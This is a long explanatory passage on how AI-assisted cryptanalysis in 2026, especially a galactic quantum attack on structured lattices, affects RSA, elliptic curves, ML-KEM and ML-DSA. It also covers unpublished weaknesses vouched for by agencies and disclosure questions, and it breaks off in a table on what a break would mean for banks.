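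In *On the Security of 1024-bit RSA and 160-bit Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, written when both key sizes were still common, Bos, Kaihara and colleagues (2009) judged the risk to 1,024-bit RSA to be small until at least 2014 and expected 160-bit curves to stay safe for much longer. No publicly known attack has contradicted either forecast so far. In the same year, the group used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to find a discrete logarithm on a 112-bit curve, which takes around 2^56 steps. A 256-bit curve needs about 2^72 times as many. By comparison, factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about 2^35 times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

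Elliptic curves have this larger margin because nobody has found a sieve that works against them. A sieve collects numbers that factor into small primes and combines them. Points on a suitable curve have no known equivalent of small primes, so a 256-bit curve can offer more security than a 2,048-bit RSA key.

If someone found a sieve for elliptic curves, their short keys would become a serious weakness. If the number of steps followed the same formula as for the factoring sieve, breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 2^47 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second could finish in less than two days. Moving to a 384-bit curve would raise the number of steps only to about 2^56.

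### Quantum computers

The quantum threat depends on how large a machine Shor's algorithm needs. Qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer would have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable one. Estimates of how many physical qubits it would need have fallen steeply. In a 2025 paper, Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that fewer than a million could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week. His estimate assumes error rates slightly lower than those of Google's current machines. *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, which Google published alongside the paper, attributes the fall since 2019 to better algorithms and better error correction.

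| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2,048-bit RSA | 1 billion | – |
| 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Caltech and Oratomic, 2026 | 2,048-bit RSA | About 100,000 | Three months |
| Caltech and Oratomic, 2026 | P-256 curve | About 26,000 | A few days |

The 2026 figures come from a team at Caltech and Oratomic, a start-up, and appear in *The qubit count just collapsed*. They don't simply continue the earlier figures, because they assume different hardware. Google's estimates are for qubits made from superconducting circuits, which are fast but stay in fixed places. The Caltech team assumes qubits made from individual atoms that the machine can move around, which allows more efficient error correction but makes each operation slower. Aaronson stressed that the researchers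 were not calling a quantum computer able to break encryption "imminent". Physicists at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms in an array in 2025, but running a long calculation on that many without errors is much harder than holding them in place.

In late October 2026 the French company Alice & Bob published another estimate that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take far fewer qubits than people had thought. Reducing the number of qubits often increases other requirements, and the tradeoff can also run the other way. Oded Regev's variant of Shor's algorithm cuts the number of steps in each quantum run from about n² to n^1.5 for an n-bit number, a factor of 45 at 2,048 bits if one ignores constants. But in its original form, it also raises the number of qubits from about n to n^1.5.

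A quantum computer would probably break elliptic curves before RSA, the reverse of the order on ordinary computers. The qubits and time that Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on key length, so the short keys that make elliptic curves convenient for banks also make them easier for a quantum computer to break. In the Caltech estimate, breaking P-256 takes about a quarter as many qubits as breaking 2,048-bit RSA, and much less time.

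AI is also helping to make the quantum attacks more precise. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026), a system for AI agents that design quantum algorithms, includes theorems about complete attack programs for 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Each program has at least a 99% chance of success if the key meets certain conditions, and the theorems put limits on the number of operations, the time and the space it needs. The RSA program takes 112 measured samples and the P-256 program makes 4,714 repetitions, but nobody has yet built a quantum computer that could run either.

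## The 2026 quantum attack on lattice encryption

Governments and technology companies plan to protect against Shor's algorithm by replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The security of both depends on lattice problems that cryptographers expected to be hard even for a quantum computer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on a family of problems that includes these. The attack is a major theoretical result, but at the key sizes in use it is far slower than older attacks, which were already too slow to be practical.

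### Equations with small errors

A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding and subtracting copies of a few fixed arrows, like the corners of the squares in the HAWK example. ML-KEM hides its private key in a lattice using learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from slightly wrong equations.

Suppose the secret is the pair (5, 3), and all arithmetic wraps round at 17, so 18 becomes 1. The key's owner picks random pairs of public numbers, combines each pair with the secret, then raises or lowers each answer by 1.

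| Public numbers | True answer | Error | Published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 4 × 5 + 7 × 3 = 41, which wraps to 7 | +1 | 8 |
| 10 and 2 | 10 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 56, which wraps to 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 and 12 | 3 × 5 + 12 × 3 = 51, which wraps to 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 and 9 | 6 × 5 + 9 × 3 = 57, which wraps to 6 | −1 | 5 |

School algebra on the first two rows gives (5, 3) with the true answers but (15, 12) with the published ones, even though each published answer is off by only 1. An attacker can still find the secret by trying all 289 possible pairs, because only (5, 3) comes within 1 of all four published answers. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard, has far too many possible secrets for this to work. Its arithmetic wraps round at 3,329, and its secret consists of 512 whole numbers between −3 and 3, which allows about 2^1437 possibilities.

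If you treat the answers as coordinates, the four true answers make the point (7, 5, 0, 6) in four dimensions. The points from all the possible secrets, repeated every 17 steps in each direction, form a lattice. The published answers make the point (8, 4, 1, 5), which is 2 away from the true point, and the attacker has to find the lattice point nearest to the published one. In hundreds of dimensions, the best practical methods take exponential time.

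### What structure adds

In the example, every equation has its own random numbers. With 512 secret numbers and 512 equations, that would require generating and multiplying 262,144 random numbers. ML-KEM saves most of this work by arranging the secret into polynomials with 256 coefficients each and getting 256 equations from a single row of random numbers. Each new row is the previous one shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. A row of 1, 2, 3, 4 is followed by −4, 1, 2, 3 and then by −3, −4, 1, 2. ML-KEM-512 needs only four starting rows of 256 numbers, or 1,024 in all.

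The ring degree, n, is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the rank, k, is the number of polynomials in the secret. The 512 in ML-KEM-512 is the product of its rank, 2, and its ring degree, 256.

| Kind of problem | Ring degree n | Rank k | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with errors, unstructured | 1 | Hundreds | FrodoKEM |
| Module learning with errors | 256 | 2 to 8 | ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
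| Ring learning with errors | Hundreds or thousands | 1 | Some homomorphic encryption |

Structure also makes keys shorter, which matters for web servers and chip cards. The smallest public key in FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme that NIST considered but did not choose, is 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512.

An attacker may be able to use the repetition too. For years this seemed a small risk. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure. But there were warning signs in 2016 and 2017, when researchers showed that a quantum computer could quickly find fairly short arrows in ideal lattices, which have rank 1. These arrows could be up to about 2^√n times as long as the shortest, or some 65,000 times when n is 256, and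 an attacker needs one much closer to the shortest. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of what post-quantum cryptography could fall back on, therefore treats those algorithms as a problem for the theory behind structured lattices and not for real keys.

Designers usually estimate the strength of a structured scheme as if it had no structure. In early 2026, *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) showed that this fails for realistic parameters, because an attacker can use the symmetries of the ring to improve hybrid attacks, which guess part of the secret and compute the rest. *Careful with the Ring* (Hou and Jiang, 2026), published around the same time, also strengthened hybrid attacks, using the same kind of ring as ML-KEM. In July, Mythos used a symmetry to halve the dimensions of the search against HAWK. None of these results broke ML-KEM, but well before November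 they had cast doubt on the assumption that structure does not weaken a scheme.

### The running time

Otto reports that Anthropic produced its four papers with unreleased Claude models and shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The attack in the main paper works on structured lattices of small rank built on power-of-two cyclotomic rings. These are the rings that follow the shift-and-change-sign rule, with n equal to a power of two such as 256.

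CIRG, the panel of cryptographers that reviewed the work, gives the running time of the attack as

n^(poly(k) log n)

where n is the ring degree and k is the rank. Taking logarithms to base 2, log n is 8 when n is 256, because 256 is 2^8. The expression poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k, such as k² or 5k³. The formula leaves out some smaller factors. When k stays fixed, the exponent grows only as fast as log n, so the running time is quasi-polynomial. The best earlier attacks were exponential in n.

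Aaronson concluded from the attack that the ring and module versions of learning with errors "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", so some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography aren't really post-quantum. He is correct in the asymptotic sense he meant, which concerns how the difficulty grows as keys get larger. But banks use keys of a fixed size, and for those the formula suggests that the encryption is still hard for a quantum computer to break.

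### Why the standards survive

When n is 256, n^(log n) is 256^8, or 2^64. The attack's full running time is 2^64 raised to the power poly(k), so at k = 2 it depends on how large poly(k) is. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need. It found that even 2^1000 would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards, under assumptions that favour the attacker. If the formula were exact, poly(k) would therefore have to be at least 16 for ML-KEM-512.

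A rough calculation shows where the new attack would become faster than the older ones. It assumes that k stays at 2, that the older attacks take 2^128 steps when n is 256, and that their exponent doubles whenever n does. It also assumes that poly(k) is exactly 16, which is generous to the attacker.

| Ring degree n | Older attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
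| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

The new attack becomes faster than the old ones somewhere above n = 4,096, where both need more than 2^2,000 steps. By comparison, if every atom in the observable universe had performed 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be about 2^384. Theorists call an algorithm galactic if it outperforms others only on problems too large to solve in practice, and CIRG applies the word to this attack.

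The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use a larger k, which makes the new attack slower. The attack's speed-up comes from increasing n, which stays at 256 in every version of both standards. ML-KEM's three versions set k to 2, 3 and 4. If poly(k) grew as k², going from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 would multiply the exponent of the new attack by four, but would only about double the exponent of older attacks.

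Ryan includes FN-DSA, the standard that NIST is preparing from the signature scheme Falcon, among the schemes whose security analysis the result could affect. Its stronger version gets its extra strength by doubling the ring degree n from 512 to 1,024, which by the formula raises the new attack's exponent by less than a quarter. FN-DSA is not broken either, but if someone greatly improved the attack, its larger version would add less protection than ML-KEM's.

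Raising k is not a guaranteed defence, though. *Beyond LWE* describes a known way to turn a problem of rank k into one of rank 1 by using a much larger wrap-around number. For ML-KEM-512, that number would be 3,329², or about 11 million. The conversion makes the errors more than 22 times larger in proportion, so the new problem is harder than an ordinary one of rank 1. But in theory, the conversion means that the module and ring versions are not fundamentally different, and a good enough attack on one would carry over to the other.

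A quantum computer could break RSA using Shor's algorithm with far less effort than the lattice attack would take. Gidney's 2025 design for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number needs several billion (about 2^33) of the most resource-intensive quantum operations. CIRG therefore recommends continuing to move to post-quantum methods. A bank that stayed with RSA because of the lattice result would be more exposed to quantum attack.

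### The case for unstructured lattices

Lattice cryptography has long had a theoretical advantage over RSA. Nobody has proved that the problems behind either one are hard, but for lattices there are proofs that a random key is about as hard to break as the worst case of a related problem. RSA has no such guarantee, so the keys people generate could be easier to break than the hardest ones. *Beyond LWE* explains that the proofs for the ring and module versions start from problems on structured lattices. If a quantum computer can solve those problems quickly, the proofs give much less assurance that the keys are hard to break.

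This affects ML-KEM less than one might expect, because its real parameters never met the conditions of the proofs. *Beyond LWE* reports that ML-KEM's errors are too small for one of the published theorems to apply, but adds that this does not provide an attack. ML-KEM's security has always depended mainly on how well its actual key sizes withstand the best known attacks, and Anthropic has not changed that.

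The November papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. The speed-up does not apply when n is 1 and k accounts for all the size. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or not. Other results in the release add to the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and Otto reports that all three of the remaining papers support it. CIRG regards this as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured systems are secure against quantum computers. The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on the effort put into it, but few people have had better tools for such a search.

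Two earlier attempts to break lattice encryption with a quantum computer would have done much more damage if they had worked, because they targeted learning with errors in general. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for it, but two readers independently found a fatal mistake within about a week. In 2026 a paper by Simon proposed a fast algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a puzzle about quantum states. Oded Regev had shown in 2002 that solving this puzzle would also solve important lattice problems. In August Bernstein (2026) drew attention to a computer-checked refutation by Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry. They had shown that the amount of computation Simon's method needs, after allowing for how seldom it succeeds, grows at least as fast as 2^(n/9), where n measures the size of the puzzle, so it grows exponentially, as it does for the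 methods people already had.

Anthropic's claim is narrower than either of those, because its attack does not apply to unstructured lattices. Specialists had the drafts for two weeks before publication. The narrower scope is also a reason to take the attack seriously, since the earlier signs of weakness were in structured lattices too.

### Attacks for ordinary computers

A quantum attack can't harm a bank until someone has a quantum computer capable of running it. Attacks that run on ordinary computers would matter sooner, and two kinds appeared in the same autumn.

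In October 2026, Gao, Han and Hu proved in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* that ordinary computers can recover the secrets of versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA of increasing size in slightly less than exponential time. They worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, contributing ideas and checking the models' derivations. The method guesses one secret number at a time. A wrong guess lengthens a certain arrow by an amount known in advance, so the attacker can recognise the right guess by comparing lengths, without knowing any of the other secret numbers. The attacker can't measure these lengths directly but can estimate them well enough from a very large list of random samples. The same list works for every guess, and building it takes most of the computation.

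The time needed to attack ML-KEM is roughly 2^(N / (2 ln ln N)), where N is the total number of secret numbers, leaving out terms that become negligible as N grows. The saving comes from ln ln N, which grows very slowly. It is 1.8 for N = 512 and does not double until N reaches about 8 × 10^16. At N = 512, the formula gives 2^140, close to NIST's minimum of about 2^143, but the omitted terms can be large at this size. The attack also needs as much memory as time, and nobody could build a memory with 2^140 entries. Gao and colleagues state that they have not shown any loss of security for the key sizes in the standards.

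The result complicates the case for unstructured lattices because it also covers FrodoKEM. Removing the structure gives an attacker one less thing to exploit, but the attack relies on small secrets and errors, which designers use in both structured and unstructured schemes to make encryption efficient and reliable.

CIRG also mentions a separate group of attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks also run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. Szeider calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound is just an exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer's memory. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026), which examines whether the OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms would help ordinary computers simulate quantum ones, judges both unlikely to be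 practical. An attack built on either algorithm is therefore also unlikely to be practical.

### How cryptographers read the result

Interpretations of the result hardly differ on the immediate danger. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's verdict in its headline and also reports the view of Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT that the work won't threaten today's encryption. Both can be right, since Kalai was talking about keys in use. Ryan answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the result breaks the standards. He advises organisations that already use them to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys or algorithms could introduce a mistake that exposes more data than the attack would. He expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the result means.

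NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it was confident in the standards, but it gave no figures. Outsiders have to rely on CIRG's estimate to judge that confidence, and for now the estimate supports it.

Otto reports that Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat, but that the company is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run. It still ranks both among "the strongest public key algorithms available". CIRG is more cautious about the attack. It considers improvements to the attack likely in the near future and leaves open whether they will reduce the resources needed to break real keys.

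CIRG's caution seems wiser. Majdoddin and several Claude models greatly improved the autumn's other galactic algorithm, Anthropic's method for 3-SAT, within days of starting work on it. The lattice attack may not have as much room for improvement, but a company's first attempt to improve its own attack is weak evidence of what others will achieve once they have the paper. In the first week, nobody appears to have published a version that comes near the real key sizes.

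Soghoian complained on 4 December that people were mixing up the lattice papers with the government's warning of 2 December. The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the undisclosed weaknesses behind the warning are unrelated to the papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. This removes one reason to distrust ML-KEM, though it depends on the two companies' word.

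### What would change the verdict

The figure to watch is the estimated amount of computation the attack needs at n = 256 and k = 2, the values used in ML-KEM-512. To bring ML-KEM-512 below NIST's lowest security threshold, someone would have to cut the attack's exponent from more than 1,000 to less than 143. Even then, the attack would need a quantum computer far beyond anything planned for Shor's algorithm, so NIST would have time to respond. Based on the formula, one possible response is a scheme with n = 128 and k = 4, which has the same 512 secret numbers but less structure. If poly(k) grew as k², this change would roughly triple the exponent, but it would require twice as many random numbers and a new standard that would have to be installed everywhere.

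An improvement that removed the dependence on k would be much worse, because the running time would stay quasi-polynomial however designers divided their secret numbers between n and k. Neither a larger rank nor a smaller ring would then restore the lost security. Such an attack would probably also work on unstructured lattices, which are the extreme case of a large k. The only remedy would then be methods that don't use lattices, such as HQC, which NIST has already chosen as a backup.

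For a bank in 2027, the most serious discovery would be a version of the November attack that runs on ordinary computers. It could expose traffic that people had already recorded, unless a second encryption method also protected it. Such an attack would be easy to confirm. Anthropic demonstrated its attack on HAWK by recovering two practice keys, and anyone with a similar attack on structured lattices could do the same with a scaled-down version of ML-KEM. Nobody can test the November attack that way because no existing machine could run it, so for now people can only calculate on paper how much computing it would need.

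## How much weight unpublished discoveries deserve

Anyone with the training can check Anthropic's lattice attack, but only a small group can examine the discoveries behind the US government's warning of 2 December. Claim B, that undisclosed discoveries weaken some deployed encryption, therefore rests on testimony. That testimony is now strong enough to accept that the discoveries exist. It is much weaker evidence of which algorithms they affect, and outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about how much easier an attack has become.

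### Who has vouched for them

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models, and that the government's warning had referred to these. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times*, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", but said it posed no immediate threat. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the remark and adds that the NSA had briefed Whitehouse's agency.

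That briefing means there are fewer independent sources than there seem to be. The British heard from the NSA, and the NSA heard from the companies, so both might have repeated any mistake the companies made. But the NSA employs mathematicians who could check the work, and "valid" suggests that someone did. The best corroboration is that two companies found weaknesses separately. However, they did not say they had found the same one, and if they found different ones, each was found by only one company.

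CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has revealed how serious the weaknesses are, including whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

### What the discoveries could be

At least five kinds of discovery might have prompted the warning, and they would have left different traces in what officials and companies said.

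| Possible discovery | What one would expect | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lattice attack | One company; a warning about ML-KEM | Two companies; the NSA still recommends ML-KEM |
| DeepMind's attacks on 1,024-bit RSA | Google as the source; no secrecy, since the work is public | Anthropic and OpenAI as the sources; methods withheld |
| A cheaper quantum attack on RSA and elliptic curves | A warning that quantum computers will be dangerous sooner | The NSA mentioned the discoveries "alongside" its quantum concerns |
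| A fast general method of factoring on ordinary computers | No RSA key of any length accepted, even briefly | The NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap |
| A partial weakening of RSA or elliptic curves on ordinary computers | Longer keys as a stopgap; a faster move to new methods | Both |

The companies themselves have ruled out the lattice papers. A quantum attack that needs fewer resources remains a possible explanation, but "weaknesses" would be a strange word for it, because it is already well known that a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves. The companies also ruled out a software flaw by locating the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics".

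The guidance is hard to reconcile with a fast factoring method. If the exponent in the number field sieve's formula fell from 1/3 to 1/4, a 3,072-bit key would be about as weak as a 1,024-bit key is now, and nobody would offer it as a stopgap. A smaller improvement would be consistent with the guidance. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant in the formula fell from 1.923 to 1.526. Factoring a 2,048-bit key would then take about 2^93 steps instead of 2^117, and a 3,072-bit key about 2^110 instead of 2^139. At the RSA-260 computation's price per step, breaking the shorter key would cost about $2 billion and breaking the longer one about $300 trillion. An agency that knew of such an attack could honestly call it significant, deny that it was an immediate and widespread threat, and accept 3,072-bit keys for a few more years.

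A partial attack on elliptic curves would fit equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, quotes Cloudflare's Matthew Prince as saying that "there are things worse than" cracking 2,048-bit RSA. Breaking elliptic curves would be worse, because current web connections use RSA mainly for signatures and elliptic curves for key agreement, so an attack on the curves could expose recorded traffic as well as allow forgery. However, Mowshowitz supplied the reference to RSA in brackets, so Prince may have meant something else.

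So a partial weakening is the best guess, but it is harder to contradict than a more specific guess would be, because "partial" covers everything from the loss of two bits of security to the loss of forty.

### Whether the agencies would say

The NSA breaks codes as well as making them. If it had learned of a general factoring method, it would have alerted every government whose messages it reads by removing RSA from its guidance. It could be accepting 3,072-bit RSA keys to hide such a discovery.

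The NSA has misled users of cryptography before, in a case that Kostyuk and Landau (2022) studied. In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. The generator used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone who knew the number d for which P = dQ could predict all its later output, including encryption keys, from about 32 bytes. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007, but NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness.

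Dual_EC is an imperfect parallel. Only someone who knew d could exploit it, so the NSA may have thought it risked little by letting Americans use the generator too. But anyone who discovers a mathematical attack can use it. If RSA had been broken, advising classified networks to fall back on longer RSA keys would expose American secrets to anyone else who found the attack. The NSA might take that risk for a few weeks, but hardly for years. The secret would also be hard to keep, since staff at two AI companies, Cloudflare's chief executive and British officials already know something.

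The guidance is still some evidence against a general break, though the possibility of concealment weakens it. The list of algorithms that the NSA told its readers to remove is much weaker evidence. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA had not approved any of them for national security systems, so it could have issued the same list without any new discovery.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Outsiders have tried before to guess what the NSA knows. The IBM team that designed the DES cipher knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, about sixteen years before academics did. The method is to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and see how the encrypted results differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would predict reveal information about the key.

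DES resists differential cryptanalysis because of its S-boxes, eight small substitution tables that IBM had chosen with the attack in mind. IBM couldn't explain the choice without revealing the attack. Critics saw that the tables were not random, and some suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in them. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis around 1990, they found that even small changes to the tables could make DES much weaker, so the design that had aroused suspicion was in fact protecting the cipher. The critics were right, though, that the 56-bit key was too short. The NSA had encouraged IBM to accept that length, and it eventually made DES insecure.

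This history gives some support to the worst fears of 2026, since it shows that a company and a government can keep a major discovery secret for years. It gives less support to attempts to infer such secrets from odd details in official documents. Critics in the 1970s correctly sensed that something was being kept from them, but they suspected that the S-boxes had been weakened when they had in fact been strengthened. A secret of this kind would probably be harder to keep today. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 in computing, and a rival lab could afford many searches at that price.

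### The riddle of 2015

In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would begin moving to post-quantum methods "in the not too distant future". It advised organisations that had not yet adopted elliptic curves to wait for these methods and avoid spending much on the curves. It also dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its approved list, but kept the 384-bit curve and allowed RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more.

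The advice puzzled cryptographers, because the NSA had spent years promoting elliptic curves and nobody outside the agency knew of a large quantum computer on the way. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Alfred Menezes and Neal Koblitz, one of the two inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, examines the resulting theories. The NSA might have found a way to break elliptic curves, or known that quantum computers were further along than the public thought. It might have wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Dual_EC scandal, or to lure Russia and China into wasting money. Koblitz and Menezes did not claim to know the real reason. The NSA said it had to start planning early because military equipment stays in service for decades.

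No secret break from 2015 has come to light in the eleven years since. In December 2026, the NSA offered the same key sizes as stopgaps that it had listed in its 2015 announcement. Filippo Valsorda and others tried to infer recent discoveries from the NSA's preference for larger curves, but the NSA already had that preference in 2015. Their guess about 256-bit curves may still be right.

One large difference is that in 2015 people only theorized that there was a discovery, whereas in 2026 the agencies and the discoverers have both announced one.

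### What the witnesses stand to gain

Scott Aaronson had little to gain from his warnings. He wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him directly, and that one critic had demanded that his university fire him. He also had good access, and his record so far is good. He was nearly certain that the labs had unpublished results in cryptanalysis, and they did. He also predicted that some of those results would break systems in use, which has not been settled.

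His argument for taking the other rumours seriously should be treated with caution. He said that many earlier rumours about the labs' mathematics had turned out to be correct, but people are more likely to remember the rumours that came true. The P=BQP hoax circulated a week later, and nobody has produced the polynomial-time factoring algorithm that others attributed to his sources.

The companies have stronger motives, both to promote the discovery and to play down its danger. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to a photograph caption in Ben-Sasson's article, and the company published the lattice attack eleven days later. Investors like to hear that a company's unreleased models can do what no cryptographer has done. But a panic over encryption would hurt the companies' own customers and might lead Congress to restrict the companies' research. Saying that the discovery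 is important but not dangerous serves both motives. The companies said so, and they might have said so whether the truth was somewhat better or somewhat worse.

The companies' actions are more informative. Both had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is expensive, and they would be unlikely to do it just to look impressive. It suggests that they expect the weaknesses to matter within a few years, but not within weeks, because the first half of 2027 would then be too late.

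The agencies had wanted a faster migration for more than a decade, and an AI discovery was a convenient argument for it, so their advice alone would be weak evidence of one. They also chose different words for different readers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's "significant threat" with the milder joint statement issued the same day. The NSA used the stronger phrase when addressing the people it most wanted to hurry. The desire for speed explains that emphasis, but it does not explain why the companies would confirm a discovery that had never happened.

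### Proving an attack without revealing it

A lab can keep the details of a discovery secret and still give others evidence for it. In spring 2026 Google found a way to run Shor's algorithm against 256-bit elliptic curves with fewer resources. It kept the design secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that the design exists, according to Aaronson in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*. Such a proof lets others check that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

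A simple version works for discrete logarithms. Suppose someone claims to know the number k for which Q = kG, but won't reveal it. The claimant picks a random number r and sends the point R = rG. The checker then asks for either r or r + k, and tests whether rG equals R or whether (r + k)G equals R + Q. Neither number alone reveals k. Someone who doesn't know k can prepare for one request but not both, so a cheat gets caught half the time. A cheat has about one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds.

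Anthropic or OpenAI could settle some doubts about severity this way, or by solving a challenge set by outsiders on a smaller curve. Neither has done so publicly. One reason may be that the proof would reveal which algorithm is affected and roughly how far the attack reaches, which would show rivals where to look. If the attack is only theoretical, there may also be no solved example to show.

### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

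The alternative is to let trusted experts examine the unpublished work. The Cryptography Incident Review Group advises on how to disclose a break and warn the people it affects. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, Chris Peikert of Michigan and Nadia Heninger, who worked on the record factorisation of 2020 and DeepMind's RSA project. Many members specialise in lattices, so the group was better suited to its first case than it would be to an attack on elliptic curves.

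The group is independent, but only informally. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, the Anthropic engineer who factored RSA-896, announced the group and then had to explain that it was "not an Anthropic group". Members serve in a personal capacity. Otto found no public rules on how the group chooses incidents or publishes its findings, and no sign that it has formal authority. It can review only what a company decides to show it.

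Some members of CIRG have outside interests. Vinod Vaikuntanathan is affiliated with Duality Technologies, the encryption company that Shafi Goldwasser co-founded, and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group's statement of 30 November doesn't read like a defence of those interests, or of Anthropic's, because the group expected the attack to improve and urged NIST to standardise other designs, even if they were less efficient.

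That statement covers only the lattice papers. No comparable outside assessment of the discoveries behind claim B has appeared, which is the largest gap in the evidence. If CIRG confirmed that it had studied these discoveries and gave even a rough range for the cost of an attack, outsiders would learn more than they have from all the official statements so far.

### Whether labs should search, and how long they should wait

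The companies say they look for such attacks because they want to know what a model can do before they release it, and because early discovery gives defenders time. Goldwasser supports the companies, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She distinguishes slowing research from being cautious about publishing a result. In a July passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Green wrote that he thought there could be no better time for "a massive new public cryptanalysis capability", with so many new schemes still under review. His argument depends largely on the capability being public, since experts learn little from attacks they can't read.

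Searching for weaknesses also creates a secret that somebody can steal, so the companies have restricted access and tightened security. It also shifts power to those who know the results. The Rupture Brief complains that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the only people who know where the internet's encryption is weak. Some of those officials work for the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, so a bank in Brazil or India has reason to wonder whether the agency will use its early knowledge only for defence.

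Delaying publication is easiest to defend when it gives someone time to fix the problem. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) reports Prince's statement that researchers had given the industry time to act before their techniques became public. When researchers find a software flaw, they tell the developer privately, wait perhaps 90 days for a patch and then publish. If the flaw is in the mathematics, there is no single developer to tell and no patch to wait for. Replacing the method takes years, so 90 days would be far too short, but nobody has proposed another limit.

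The companies' warning that "American labs are not the only research labs" weakens the case for a long delay. If others will soon find the same attack, secrecy gains little time, and meanwhile honest researchers can't check the work or look for a defence. For the lattice papers, which threatened nobody, the delay mostly allowed rumours to grow. Aaronson didn't see why Anthropic hadn't published the papers as soon as the rumours began.

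Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This could hamper defenders. Markku-Juhani Saarinen used two commercial models to show that a claimed attack on HAWK did not work, and a strict filter might have blocked that work.

As a compromise, the agencies could name the affected algorithms and roughly estimate the resources an attack would need, while withholding the method. Banks could then decide what to replace first. But even a name would narrow the search, and a hostile government with a capable model might need little more. That is a serious objection, though the agencies have already revealed that a discovery exists, and attackers have only a few widely used public-key methods to try.

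## What a break would do to banks and critical infrastructure

A bank that learned which algorithm had failed would still have to work out what that algorithm protects and what other defenses an attacker would face. The table compares three hypothetical breaks, using the earlier example of a customer in the euro area who pays a bill by phone. In each, an attacker can easily recover the keys of one kind of cryptography, while every other kind remains secure.

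| Step | 1,024-bit RSA broken | All RSA and elliptic curves broken | AES broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the banking app | Safe | Attacker can sign a false update | Safe |
| Connecting to the bank | Safe | Attacker can pose as the bank and read many recordings | Attacker can read and alter traffic |
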